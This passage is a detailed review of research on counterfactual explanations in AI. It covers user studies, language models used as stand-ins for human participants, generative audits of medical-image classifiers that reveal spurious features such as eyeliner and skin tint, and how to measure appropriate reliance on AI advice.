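Delaney and colleagues also asked people to make counterfactuals themselves. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and chose 50 of its 107 errors. For each one, 42 computer science students learned the correct digit and the network's wrong answer, then edited the picture to help the network label it correctly. The researchers told half of them to make the smallest possible changes. In a pilot study, five more students edited 30 misclassified drawings of objects.

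The students made larger changes to the digits than three of the four algorithms, including Wachter and colleagues' method. The fourth, Revise, searches in a latent space and changed the pictures about as much as the students or more. Asking the students for the smallest changes reduced their edits, but not to the size of the algorithms' edits. The students tended to add meaningful parts. For example, when the network misclassified a helicopter as a mushroom, they drew rotor blades, while the algorithms altered a few pixels or found no counterfactual. The network gave the correct class an average probability of 0.94 on the students' edited digits, compared with 0.62 for Wachter and colleagues' method and 0.33 for Revise.

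Before making these comparisons, the researchers averaged all the students' edits of each picture. This makes the finding about size safer, because the distance from the original to an average picture can't exceed the average distance to the individual edits. But it weakens the finding that people draw typical members of the new class, because averaging removes the peculiarities of each student's drawing, while each algorithm was judged on a single picture.

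Delaney and colleagues conclude that people prefer counterfactuals close to a typical member of the new class, but the students in their study edited pictures themselves and did not choose between explanations. The editing tool apparently did not tell them when the network's decision had changed, so they could not know how small an edit would have been enough to change it. Their drawings show what people think a five should look like. A reader who wants to know why the network classified the image as a three may learn more from the less typical picture that an algorithm finds.

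In *Evaluating the Practicality of Counterfactual Explanations*, Spreitzer, Haned and van der Linden (2022) asked people whether they preferred explanations from Wachter and colleagues' method or from CARE, which also tries to keep related features consistent and respects limits on what may change. Participants read about a fictional person, Charlie, who had a low predicted income or was likely to fail a course. They rated how surprising, realistic and sensible the suggestions were, and how well the suggestions explained what Charlie would have to change. Of 135 respondents, 113 preferred CARE.

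This preference may have little to do with how CARE searches. Every participant saw CARE first, and it offered five suggestions while the other method offered one. The researchers also prevented CARE from lowering Charlie's age, whereas the other method often suggested that he would pass the course if he were younger. On the income data, the other method often suggested that he be older, which is at least possible, and the ratings differed only on the number and variety of suggestions. None of the questions tested whether participants could predict the model, so the study measured how practical the advice seemed rather than insight.

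Even flawed user studies are uncommon. Keane and colleagues surveyed 117 papers on counterfactual explanations in 2021 and found that only 36 included a user study of any kind, a share that was falling as the field grew. Kuhl's and Delaney's groups still relied on this count a year later, but it is not a figure for 2026.

### Language models as stand-ins for participants

Human studies are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun giving the same tasks to language models. *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) mentions an early attempt in which seven models replaced the human participants in a comparison of counterfactual and causal explanations and reproduced some of the conclusions. In a larger effort, Kenny and colleagues adapted five human studies for 14 multimodal models, which accept pictures as well as text.

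One of the five was Warren and colleagues' experiment. The models might already have learned the formula for blood alcohol, so Kenny and colleagues replaced it with an invented rule about five unnamed features. They gave each model five labelled examples and had it predict the labels of 300 new cases under each of three conditions. The control condition had only the examples. The causal condition added a sentence to each example naming a feature partly responsible for its label. The counterfactual condition added an altered version of each example with the opposite label.

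Eight of the 14 models had the same order of accuracy as the human groups, with counterfactuals first and the control last. Another five had a positive rank correlation with the human order. A random ranking of three conditions would match the human order one time in six, or for about two of the 14 models, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The counterfactual condition may have produced better results simply because it contained ten labelled cases, while the other two contained five. Any learner that benefits from more data should do better with ten, whether or not it learns as people do. The same problem affects human studies whose only comparison group sees no explanations, because every counterfactual is also an extra example of the model's behaviour.

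Kenny and colleagues compare only rankings, since the models' average scores need not match people's. They liken this to two faulty thermometers, which can still show which of two rooms is warmer if their errors are similar enough. A model is certain to rank two explanations as people do if its errors for the two differ by less than the gap between the human averages. That gap is 2.2 percentage points for Warren and colleagues' counterfactual and causal groups. Checking this condition requires the human results that the models were meant to replace.

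Across 26 pairs of conditions from four of the studies, more models put the two conditions in the same order as the human results when the human difference was larger (a rank correlation of 0.54). The models therefore seem most reliable as stand-ins for people when the difference is large enough for a small human study to find, and least reliable for close comparisons, which need the most participants. In a study of how explanations help people improve a model, the rankings from two of the 14 stand-ins correlated negatively with the human ranking.

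Agreement on individual answers can also be poor. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, a language model's yes-or-no predictions matched those of the human participants only about 60% of the time. 300 answers from one model also do not reflect how knowledge and attention vary among 300 people. Kenny and colleagues recommend the method as a supplement to human testing. It could help a developer with ten candidate explainers decide which three to test on people, but the results so far do not justify skipping that test.

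### A study design for measuring insight

A study of insight needs at least three randomly assigned groups that see the same decisions from one unchanging model. The first group sees no explanations, the second sees counterfactuals, and the third sees an additional ordinary case, with the model's decision, in place of each counterfactual. If the counterfactual group does better than the group without explanations but not better than the group with additional cases, the benefit probably came from having more examples. The counterfactuals should come from a working explainer and include its poor results. Kuhl and colleagues object that researchers in several earlier studies wrote the explanations themselves, which hides how often a real explainer produces unhelpful ones.

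After a learning phase of equal length, all groups predict the model's decisions on new cases without any explanations. Their score is the share of the model's decisions they predict correctly, whether or not those decisions are right. The test should include cases where the model is wrong or where a suspected spurious feature conflicts with the real one, and researchers should report the scores on these cases separately. Some cases should also be quite unlike those in the learning phase, to show how far participants' knowledge extends.

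Participants then mark each feature as relevant or irrelevant and get credit only for correct marks. The researchers ask about satisfaction last and report the answers separately. Asking participants how confident they are in each prediction is also useful, because an explanation that makes people more certain of wrong answers has done harm even if their accuracy stays the same.

The number of participants a study needs depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. If each person answers 20 test cases and gets about 60% right, chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 20), or 11 percentage points. Suppose that people's real ability also varies, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The combined standard deviation is then about 15 points, and researchers would need about 165 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 4.6 points at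 the usual 5% significance level. That was the difference between Warren and colleagues' counterfactual and control groups. With 22 people per group, roughly as many as in the first Alien Zoo experiments, researchers could expect to detect only differences of about 12.5 points or more.

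## Finding out which features a model uses

A counterfactual can show that a skin-cancer classifier changes its answer about one mole when the mole is made lighter. A hospital considering buying the classifier needs to know whether lightening a mole changes its answer in general, and what other changes do. To find out, researchers have produced counterfactuals for many images and had doctors name the differences.

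Such an audit starts with a sample of images like those the classifier will receive in use. A generative model makes two versions of each image, one that the classifier classifies as benign and one that it classifies as malignant. Doctors then describe how the two versions differ, without knowing which is which. They compare the versions with each other rather than with the original because the generator may leave traces on everything it produces. If it blurs every image slightly, a comparison with the original would make blur look like something the classifier responds to. The auditors count the descriptions and sort the named features into those with a medical reason to affect the diagnosis and those without one. Finally, they change each suspect feature on its own, in images not used in the search, and check whether the classifier's output changes. They test the features separately because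 the two versions usually differ in several ways, and the classifier may have responded to only one of them.

### Five skin-cancer classifiers

In *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) carried out most of this procedure on classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless spots that resemble it. Their preprint, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, describes the methods in full, and a chapter of DeGrave's 2024 dissertation, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, revises some of the interpretations.

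The audit covered five classifiers. DeepDerm reproduces a well-known academic model whose makers had compared its performance to that of dermatologists. ModelDerm 2018 is an early version of a product later approved for use in Europe. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) are phone apps, and the auditors extracted the networks from their Android installation files. SIIM-ISIC imitates the winner of a 2020 competition, which ran 90 networks on eight flipped or rotated copies of each image. Those 720 evaluations per prediction were too many for an audit, so SIIM-ISIC uses three networks. Other developers declined to share their models. None of the five classifiers performed satisfactorily on 282 photographs that none of them had trained on.

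The generator takes an image and a target score, chosen from ten ranges between 0 and 1. It learns to produce a realistic image that gets roughly the target score from the classifier and from which it can approximately restore the original. DeGrave and colleagues adapted it from an existing method, Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration, with one change that is important for an audit. In the older method, a second network compares each generated image with real images that received the same score, which rewards the generator for copying anything typical of them. If the photographs that score as malignant often contain a ruler, for example, the generator may add rulers even though the classifier ignores them. The new version compares generated images with real images of every score, which reduces the reward for adding a ruler. DeGrave and colleagues also relaxed the requirement to restore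 the original until the changes were large enough to see.

The auditors trained ten generators, one for each of five classifiers on each of two collections: ordinary photographs and dermoscopic images, which are taken through a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin. Training each generator took between a week and a month on one graphics card. The auditors then discarded pairs that had visible flaws or did not fall on opposite sides of the classifier's threshold. They kept an original only if its pairs passed for all five classifiers, so the findings describe images on which all five generators worked. That left 92 of the 889 ordinary photographs, and they used 100 dermoscopic images to match.

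Two dermatologists, each with six years' experience, independently examined the pairs in random order. For each pair, they first said which image looked more like a melanoma, then listed the differences. They described the first 100 pairs in their own words. The auditors grouped these descriptions into a menu for the remaining pairs, and the dermatologists could still add new terms. A set of 20 pairs took about half an hour, so the 960 pairs (192 originals for five classifiers) must have taken each dermatologist around 24 hours.

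The auditors gave an attribute a direction only if it was stronger in one kind of image more than twice as often as in the other. For example, if the dermatologists saw more hair in the benign image in 30 pairs and in the malignant image in 12, hair counts as a benign attribute. If the counts were 30 and 18, hair would have no clear direction. The rule ignores the total number of pairs, so a split of six to two would also qualify, although eight coin tosses split at least that unevenly 29% of the time. This matters mostly for the rarer attributes.

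The main attributes were these:

| Attribute | Effect on the classifiers | Medical standing |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Towards malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Dermatologists use it the same way |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually towards malignant | Dermatologists use it the same way |
| Irregular network of pigment | Towards malignant in dermoscopic images for DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD | Dermatologists use it the same way |
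| Blue or white veil over the lesion | Towards malignant, most often for SIIM-ISIC | A specific sign of melanoma |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Either way, depending on the classifier | Possible sun damage, but not in diagnostic guidelines |
| Hair on the surrounding skin | Usually towards benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes towards malignant in photographs | Doubtful, though it may show where on the body the lesion is |
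| Pink tint across the image | Either way, depending on the classifier | Almost certainly an effect of lighting or camera settings |
| Darker surrounding skin | Towards malignant in photographs | Unclear, because it could be shadow, skin tone or a larger lesion |

The classifiers agreed much more about the lesion than about the surrounding skin. ModelDerm's reversed response to dark lesions appeared only on dermoscopic images, a type it had never trained on. A classifier can therefore use a medically sound feature wrongly, so an auditor has to check both which features it uses and which way each one shifts the prediction. Scanoma agreed most closely with the dermatologists about which image in a pair looked more malignant, although other classifiers were more accurate at detecting melanoma.

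The counterfactuals also helped to distinguish reasonable errors from strange ones. Scanoma classified one harmless lesion as malignant partly because it was dark and had an irregular pigment network. Dermatologists on the research team said they would have taken a biopsy for the same reasons. The app misclassified another harmless lesion partly because the surrounding skin lacked a net-like pattern, which dermatologists would be unlikely to consider a sign of malignancy.

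DeGrave and colleagues confirmed the effect of one suspected feature, colour, by changing it alone. They shifted the colours of all 20,260 dermoscopic images without changing the lightness, then ran the classifiers again. Pinker images got lower malignancy scores from DeepDerm and higher ones from Scanoma, as the counterfactuals had suggested. But how often the dermatologists named an attribute was a poor guide to how much it affected a classifier's output. They noted a pinker background most often for SIIM-ISIC, in 42% of pairs, but the colour shift affected DeepDerm most, lowering its output by 0.17 on average.

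This test was not ideal because the images were not held out. The generators had trained on the same collection, and at least two of the classifiers had trained on images from the same archive. The researchers also had no tool that could remove a single feature, such as an irregular pigment network, without changing anything else. When they changed brightness, their conclusions depended on the method they used. Most of the findings in the table therefore rest on the counterfactuals alone. Sometimes a physical test is possible. DeGrave describes a study of another skin-cancer classifier in which investigators compared its output before and after marking patients' skin with purple surgical ink, and found that the ink affected the result.

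### Changing one attribute at a time

In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) had a program find single attributes that affected the classifier, then asked experts what each one was. This differs from producing two complete images and asking doctors what had changed. They covered eight tasks in three kinds of image. The classifiers predicted cataracts, low haemoglobin and high blood sugar from photographs of the front of the eye; sex, smoking and high blood pressure from photographs of the retina; and abnormality and race from chest X-rays.

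Lang and colleagues trained StylEx, a generative adversarial network, to reproduce each image closely enough for the classifier to give the same output. It therefore has to preserve details the classifier uses, even subtle ones. StylEx represents each image internally as 5,952 numbers, many of which control a visible attribute. The researchers discarded the first 2,048 because changing them tended to alter images coarsely and unrealistically. They raised and lowered each of the rest by four standard deviations on 1,000 images and recorded how often the classifier's output changed by more than 0.15. They kept an attribute if this happened in roughly 10% of the images of both classes, or 20% of one class, and if raising and lowering it had opposite effects. They adjusted these percentages for each classifier to leave about ten attributes, so the number kept doesn't show how many features the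 classifier uses.

A panel of clinicians, social scientists and engineers then viewed animations of each attribute in five images, along with the resulting changes in prediction. A clinician first described the change, the social scientists added their notes, and everyone reviewed the literature before a joint discussion. For each attribute, the panel tried to write down what was changing, why it might help the classifier, and what further study could test the explanation.

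Some attributes served as a check that the method worked. The cataract classifier responded to the spoke-shaped opacities that eye doctors look for, and the X-ray classifier responded to an enlarged heart. Others were clearly undesirable. Thicker, denser eyeliner raised the predicted probability of low haemoglobin. Lang and colleagues had also trained the network to predict sex, and more eyeliner raised the predicted probability that the patient was female. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, so the panel suspected that the classifier was using make-up as a sign of sex. The panel wanted this confounding dealt with before anyone used such a model.

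Darker chest X-rays were more likely to be classified as abnormal. The panel's explanation was that staff often take X-rays of very sick patients in bed with a portable machine, and the exposure of these images varies more. A developer could test this by analysing portable and standard X-rays separately. (The paper calls the dark images overexposed in one place and underexposed in another. Overexposure darkens an X-ray but brightens an ordinary photograph, so it is safer for an audit to record "darker".)

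StylEx can separate a subtle attribute from a more striking one that changes alongside it, but the experts who interpreted the attributes saw the effect on the prediction as they did so. DeGrave and colleagues blinded their experts but showed them all the changes at once. An auditor could combine the two methods by having blinded experts describe one attribute at a time.

### Newer work on retinas, X-rays and tissue

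Since then, diffusion models have made the images more convincing. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, turned photographs of healthy retinas into ones showing diabetic eye disease, and the reverse. They trained their diffusion model on 46,921 images from a screening programme plus 2,631 from two other collections, which contain many more severe cases. Experts could not pick out the generated image from among real ones with ordinary retinal photographs, but they did better than chance with cross-sectional scans of the retina.

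To draw realistic signs of disease, Ilanchezian and colleagues also used the gradient of a second, less accurate classifier trained to resist adversarial noise. They kept this gradient within a certain angle of the ordinary classifier's. The resulting lesions therefore show what the pair of classifiers responds to. That is good enough for teaching students or patients, the use the researchers have in mind, but an auditor would want to confirm that the ordinary classifier alone responds to each attribute.

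Other recent images illustrate a disease but don't show which features a separate classifier uses. *Ordinal Diffusion Models for Color Fundus Images* (2026) starts from a healthy retina and generates increasingly severe disease while largely preserving the blood vessels and other anatomy. A map of the differences between these images shows the lesions the generator has learned to add, but a hospital's classifier might or might not rely on those lesions.

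*Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers that Provide Explainability and Uncertainty* (2025) avoids this gap by using one network both to classify images and to generate counterfactuals. The network reconstructs the image under each possible diagnosis and predicts the diagnosis that gives the smallest error. The reconstructions also serve as counterfactuals. In the published examples, a melanoma changes colour and intensity to become a healthy spot, and a chest X-ray loses some of the signs of fluid around the lungs. This approach could make future classifiers easier to inspect, but it doesn't explain a classifier that a hospital has already bought.

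*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) computes the images directly from the classifier, without a generator. The images are meant for clinicians who need to understand how a model fails, but the paper leaves testing whether clinicians find them useful for audits to future work. *Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays to enhance diagnostic learning* tests whether medical students and doctors can tell altered X-rays from real ones and whether an image's source affects their treatment plans. These questions matter for teaching but don't address what a classifier has learned.

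Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, considers the dermatology procedure readily applicable to pathology. In their tissue test, Bender and colleagues could check whether counterfactuals changed the spurious feature because they had created it themselves. A pathologist auditing a real product wouldn't know in advance which features were spurious.

### What heatmaps miss and what they catch

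Most audits of medical images use heatmaps, which colour each part of the image by its feature attribution. A heatmap shows which parts of the image are important to the classifier, but not which features of those parts matter. In photographs of the eye, for example, thick eyeliner and a pale eyelid margin are in almost the same place. A highlighted eyelid could mean that the classifier uses either one, and a doctor would draw very different conclusions depending on which it was. Similarly, a highlighted heart could mean that the classifier responds to the heart's size, its brightness or a pacemaker in front of it. If the heart grows in a counterfactual, size becomes a much more likely explanation.

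Heatmaps are also poor at showing features that cover the whole image, such as a pink tint, and features that are missing. If a lack of hair leads a classifier to label a lesion malignant, a heatmap can at most highlight the bare skin, and the reader has to guess what is missing, whereas a counterfactual image shows the hair.

However, a counterfactual can only show changes that its generator can make. DeGrave warns that the generators used for the skin-cancer classifiers probably struggle to change the size of a lesion, because such networks are poor at making large changes of shape. Diameter is a standard warning sign for melanoma, so its absence from the table is not evidence that the classifiers ignore it. The audit also reveals little about rare objects such as stitches, because the generators were trained on too few examples.

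A heatmap needs no generator and can highlight an object that no generator would remove. Heatmaps and separate analyses of different patient groups helped show that a pneumonia classifier relied on which hospital a patient had attended. It could infer the hospital from the markers that staff place on X-rays to label left and right. These markers are ideal for heatmaps because they are small and appear in predictable places.

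DeGrave and colleagues suspect that heatmaps would have missed most of the attributes they found. This is plausible for colour and texture, but they compared a very thorough use of counterfactuals with an often careless use of heatmaps. For example, several groups that developed COVID-19 classifiers had published only one to three heatmaps each. A fair comparison would give dermatologists heatmaps for the same 192 images, with the same blinding and the same 24 hours. Since heatmaps take far less computation, an auditor might reasonably start with them to find suspicious objects and reserve counterfactuals for colour, size, texture and anything the heatmaps leave ambiguous.

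### Features that change together

An audit is meant to support the conclusion that the classifier uses a named feature. Apart from the quirks that fidelity measures are designed to detect, the main threat to that conclusion is that the generator has changed an irrelevant feature along with a relevant one. DeGrave and colleagues claim that their modified generator lets auditors infer that every attribute that differs within a pair matters to the classifier. That seems too strong, because a dark lesion and a lack of hair, like the wolf and the snow, may change together if they usually occur together in the generator's training data. A retrained generator changed the same attributes, which rules out some accidents of training but not a correlation in the training data.

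An auditor who can edit pigment and hair separately can find out which one the model uses with four images. For example, a dark lesion without hair might score 0.80 for malignancy and a light lesion with hair 0.30. The auditor then creates the other two combinations. If the dark lesion with hair scores 0.78 and the light one without hair scores 0.32, pigment explains nearly all of the difference. If they score 0.35 and 0.75 instead, hair does. The four scores would also show whether hair matters only for dark lesions, which counting named attributes cannot show.

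The darker skin around lesions is a case where this is urgently needed. If the classifiers respond to skin tone, they may wrongly alarm people with dark skin. If they respond to shadow, the immediate fault is in the lighting, but the results could still be unequal because cameras often expose dark skin poorly. In the preprint, DeGrave and colleagues wrote that their method had uncovered a bias involving skin tone, but admitted that it could not separate skin tone from lighting. The later wording in DeGrave's dissertation fits the evidence better, because it treats bias as one possible result of the classifiers' dependence on darker surrounding skin and calls for further studies.

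StylEx should suffer less from this problem because it changes one number at a time, and Lang and colleagues describe its attributes as disentangled. Ilanchezian and colleagues, however, say that generative adversarial networks mix patients' characteristics with camera type, image quality and lighting. Predicting sex and age alongside the diagnosis helps to detect some mixtures, as it did with eyeliner, but it can't reveal that an attribute also represents camera type unless the network predicts that too. Edits may also change a patient's anatomy, and *When the Edit Changes the Patient* (2026) deals with measuring whether an edited retina still belongs to the same person.

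### When experts see what they expect

Experts can introduce errors even if the generator works perfectly. One example is the panel's discussion of corneal arcus, a pale ring around the cornea. Before the clinicians knew which way the attribute affected predicted blood sugar, they reasoned that the ring becomes more common with age, that diabetes tends to be harder to control with age, and that a thicker ring should therefore go with higher blood sugar. The classifier had instead learned to associate a thicker ring with lower blood sugar. If the effect had matched their reasoning, the panel might have accepted the explanation without looking further into the data.

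In the X-ray classifier, a higher collarbone lowered the predicted probability that a patient was Black. The panel had expected the reverse, because collarbones appear higher on portable X-rays and Black patients in the United States have higher rates of hospital admission. One possible explanation is that 75.9% of white patients' X-rays in the training data were of the type taken with portable machines, compared with 68.9% of Black patients' X-rays. Lang and colleagues still regard the matter as unresolved.

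The choice of attributes for discussion can also favour familiar explanations. The panel did not have time to discuss every attribute, so one expert in each field selected some, partly by whether the change looked physiologically plausible. This is sensible when looking for new medical knowledge, but an audit should prioritise implausible attributes because they are more likely to be faults.

Blinding prevents experts from fitting their descriptions to the classifier's answer, but they still see the lesion, and their own judgment of it may affect what they describe. The dermatologists in the skin-cancer audit had to say which image looked more like a melanoma before they listed the differences. Someone who has just chosen the darker image may look harder for other signs of melanoma in it. Auditors could reverse the two questions without adding work. They could also include pairs of images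 with the same target score, to measure how often experts report a difference that has no bearing on the classifier's decision.

The two dermatologists usually agreed on whether an attribute was present and on its direction, but not on how often it occurred. The attributes' names are also partly interpretations. In the preprint, DeGrave and colleagues wrote that increased redness in one counterfactual resembled actinic keratosis, a precancerous condition. In the dissertation, DeGrave drops that comparison and says only that the redness doesn't match the pink rim sometimes seen around melanomas. Some attributes may have no name, since Lang and colleagues found changes that their experts could see but not explain.

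### From the model to the disease

Researchers also hope to learn something new about medicine from these audits. If a classifier can predict something from an image that doctors can't, its counterfactuals might reveal a sign that doctors didn't know about. But a classifier's use of a feature shows at most that the feature was useful in its training data. Counterfactuals can't show whether the feature marks the disease in other patients.

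A thick corneal ring, which is more common in older people, predicted lower blood sugar. The panel suspected that this was because of how the patients were selected. The photographs came from a diabetes screening programme that referred the sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remained were likely to be relatively healthy. If the panel is right, the classifier's rule works within the programme, but a doctor elsewhere who took a thick ring as a sign of well-controlled diabetes would be misled.

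The same classifier associated a paler eyelid margin with high blood sugar, and Lang and colleagues present this as a possible discovery. Diabetes is linked to disease of the oil glands in the eyelids, which might cause the paleness. However, every patient in the data already had diabetes, so this explanation works only if the gland disease varies with blood sugar among people with diabetes. Make-up, hygiene and medication could also affect the eyelid. The classifier was also fairly weak, and would rank a random patient with high blood sugar above a random one without it about 70% of the time. To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to examine the glands directly in new patients, without knowing their blood sugar, and account for age and the other possible causes.

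In retinal photographs, more visible blood vessels in the layer behind the retina raised the predicted probability that a patient was male, whereas previous studies had suggested the opposite. This could be new knowledge, or it could be because the men and women in the data differed in short-sightedness or pigmentation. About 92% of the patients whose ethnicity was recorded were white, so it would be useful to repeat the analysis on photographs with more varied pigmentation.

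Brown spots around skin lesions have come closer than any of these to being confirmed as a sign of disease. No established guideline for diagnosing melanoma includes them, and DeGrave and colleagues at first listed them among attributes of debatable relevance. DeGrave's dissertation cites a later study that found sun-damaged skin more often around melanomas than around harmless moles. This is the kind of independent evidence needed to treat the spots as a sign of disease. But it doesn't support the way every classifier used them, because in some of the five, brown spots lowered the predicted likelihood of malignancy.

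## Deciding whether a system deserves trust

A hospital may know which features a skin-cancer classifier uses and still have to decide how far its doctors should follow it. People often call this a question of trust, but they use the word for several things. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) defines a user's trust as her belief that the system will help her reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. Trust so defined is an attitude, distinct from reliance, which is a behaviour, and from trustworthiness, which is the system's actual ability to help.

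A doctor may rely on a classifier more or less than she trusts it. She may follow one she doubts because she has no time to check it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that people also over-rely by mistake or to avoid responsibility for a decision. Another doctor may trust the classifier but still overrule it when she would be liable for the result. A questionnaire about trust therefore can't replace a record of what people did, and neither shows whether the system deserved their trust.

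### Why more reliance is not the goal

Suppose an AI system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Its users follow 76 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones. They reject the other four wrong answers and so choose the right ones, which brings their score to 80. A second group also sees explanations and follows 78 right answers and 19 wrong ones, for a score of 79.

| | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Wrong answers rejected | Score |
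|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 76 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 4 | 80 |
| With explanations | 78 of 80 | 19 of 20 | 1 | 79 |

Users with explanations followed the system on 97 answers, compared with 92 for users without them, but they did slightly worse. They would have scored 80 if they had followed every answer without reading anything. They were also much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. They followed 97.5% of the right answers and 95% of the wrong ones, while users without explanations followed 95% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. A researcher who counted only how often people followed the system would miss these problems and report a success.

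The score can also mislead, because it can rise when people simply follow the system more often. Suppose a system is right in 75 cases out of 100 and people follow 60% of its answers, whether right or wrong. They follow 45 right answers and reject 10 wrong ones, for a score of 55. If they follow 70% just as blindly, they score 60. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with an AI that was right on 75% of trials. Participants made appropriate decisions 61.8% of the time when they saw only the AI's overall advice, and 66.9% when they also saw explanations in words and separate advice for each type of input. The groups differed in how often they followed the AI, but not in how well they distinguished its correct advice from its errors.

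*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) therefore uses a stricter definition: people rely on a system appropriately if they can tell its correct advice from its incorrect advice and act accordingly. A doctor who follows all the advice of a very accurate system doesn't meet this definition. A hospital might reasonably prefer her results to those of a doctor who judges advice well but uses a much less accurate system. However, her results would not be evidence that the explanations had helped.

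If people don't examine explanations, the explanations can make them rely on a model more without helping them tell when it is wrong. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study in which participants took the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence instead of judging each explanation by its content. When the model was wrong, they did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. If that is typical, a high trust rating may indicate that people will do worse when the model is wrong.

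### Handing the decision to the model

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested whether counterfactuals make people more willing to let a model decide. They recruited 236 people online to estimate house prices, using artificial data modelled on the Dutch housing market, and randomly assigned each to one of four groups. One group saw no explanations and another saw feature attributions. A third saw ordinary counterfactuals, each describing a single altered house. The fourth saw interval counterfactuals, which give a range for each feature, computed with the method of Maragno and colleagues. Both kinds of counterfactual showed changes that would have lowered the model's predicted price by €50,000.

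The model was a random forest that accounted for 77% of the variation in price on test data. The researchers didn't try hard to improve it, because they wanted participants to have some reason not to choose it every time. They also didn't tell participants how accurate it was.

Participants first saw 20 houses, each with ten features, the model's prediction and, except in the control group, an explanation. They estimated each price and then learned the true one. For the next 20 houses, they saw only the features and estimated both the true price and the model's prediction before seeing the answers. For the last 30, they chose whether to estimate the price themselves or leave it to the model. The researchers hid three of the ten features for half of these houses. Participants started this part with 100 points and lost more for larger errors. A higher score gave them a better chance of winning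 a £50 gift card.

Compared with the group that saw no explanations, the results were:

| Measure | Attributions | Single counterfactuals | Interval counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price error with the model's prediction visible | No significant difference (p = 0.163) | No significant difference (p = 0.079) | Smaller (p < 0.05) |
| Error in guessing the model's prediction | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
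| Choosing the model with all features visible | No significant difference | No significant difference | More often (p < 0.01) |
| Choosing the model with three features hidden | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The experiment by Röber and colleagues is evidence that intervals are better than no explanation on two measures, but not that they are better than single counterfactuals. The researchers write that their results clearly show the superiority of intervals over the other explanations, but they also report that the types of explanation did not differ significantly. On their standardised scale, intervals reduced the price error by 0.164 and single counterfactuals by 0.123. The published p-value for single counterfactuals implies a standard error of about 0.07. If the difference between the two kinds of explanation has a similar standard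 error, then a difference of 0.041 is well within what chance would produce.

The interval group's smaller price error may also have little to do with understanding. People could see the model's prediction, and they generally made larger errors on their own than the model did, so they could improve their estimates just by staying closer to the prediction. When the prediction was hidden, the groups did not differ significantly in their estimates of the true price either. The interval group may have deferred to the model more, which would fit its choices in the last part.

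The additional reliance probably helped on average, because the model was more accurate than most participants, but letting the model estimate every house without any thought would have helped too. The experiment was poorly suited to detecting over-reliance, because participants had to choose before they saw the model's estimate and so could not reject a bad one, and no group was given a less accurate model. Röber and colleagues acknowledge that they would have to vary the model's accuracy to find out whether the trust was warranted. If intervals also made people choose a bad model more often, they would be increasing reliance without helping people judge whether the model is accurate.

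Researchers could get a partial answer from the existing data by checking whether people in the interval group made their own estimates for the houses that the model got badly wrong. This would test only whether participants had learned which kinds of house the model predicts poorly. When the researchers hid features, the explanations made no detectable difference, and every group chose the model for more than half of the houses, presumably because people felt they knew too little to make their own estimate.

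### Trust as people report it

*Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2023) shows a clearer effect of counterfactuals on reported trust. Its counterfactuals explain a model's confidence rather than its decision. In one example, the model predicts with 57.8% confidence that a 63-year-old service worker earns less than $50,000. Confidence here is the gap between the probabilities of the two classes, so the model gives the lower income a probability of 78.9% and the higher one 21.1%. If the person had been a manager, the model would have made the same prediction with 30.1% confidence.

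The search resembles that of Wachter and colleagues, but it looks for examples that change the model's confidence without changing its decision. Le and colleagues presented the results as either a table of examples or a graph of how confidence changes with one feature. They ran two experiments with 90 people each, one on predicting incomes and one on predicting which employees would leave a company. In each, 30 people saw tables, 30 saw graphs and 30 saw no explanations. Participants answered ten questions about which of three cases the model was most confident about, then rated their trust in it on a questionnaire. In both experiments, people who saw either kind of explanation scored higher on the questions and reported more trust than people who saw none (p < 0.005).

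The control group was at a severe disadvantage because it saw the features and the predicted class but no confidence figures, whereas the explanations often contained the figures needed for the answer. For example, participants might have to say whether the model was most confident about a service worker, a manager or a skilled specialist, and the table might list its confidence for all three. Participants lost two points for a wrong answer and earned one for a right answer, so guessing at random would lose them an average of one point per question. People without explanations could at least avoid a loss by answering that they didn't have enough information. A fairer control group would have seen the same number of confidence figures for ordinary cases.

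Participants' written comments suggest that many of them looked up answers without learning a rule. In one example, the model was more confident that an employee would leave if the daily rate was lower, and a question offered rates of 200, 201 and 247. One participant had seen an example in which a rate of 400 went with the highest confidence, and chose 247 because it was closest to 400. Others declined to answer because the job in the question differed from the job in the explanation, although the daily rate had the same effect for both. Graphs helped people see such trends, but many would not apply a trend beyond the range shown.

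Participants in this study never had to decide whether to accept a prediction. They also didn't learn whether the model's confidence was justified, and it may not be. A classifier that recognises wolves by the snow will be very confident that a husky in deep snow is a wolf, and a counterfactual that explains this confidence could make a reader trust the classifier more.

Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues (2025), in *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust*, found no such increase. They adapted the Alien Zoo game so that players had to choose a healthy diet within a budget for an alien on each of three planets. After a failed attempt, some players could press a help button to see a diet that would have worked. The suggestion came either from DiCE or from UFCE, an explainer that Suffian had helped develop and that also searches within limits set by the user. The control group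 had no button. The researchers analysed data from 70 of the 101 participants, with 24 in the control group, 20 in the UFCE group and 26 in the DiCE group.

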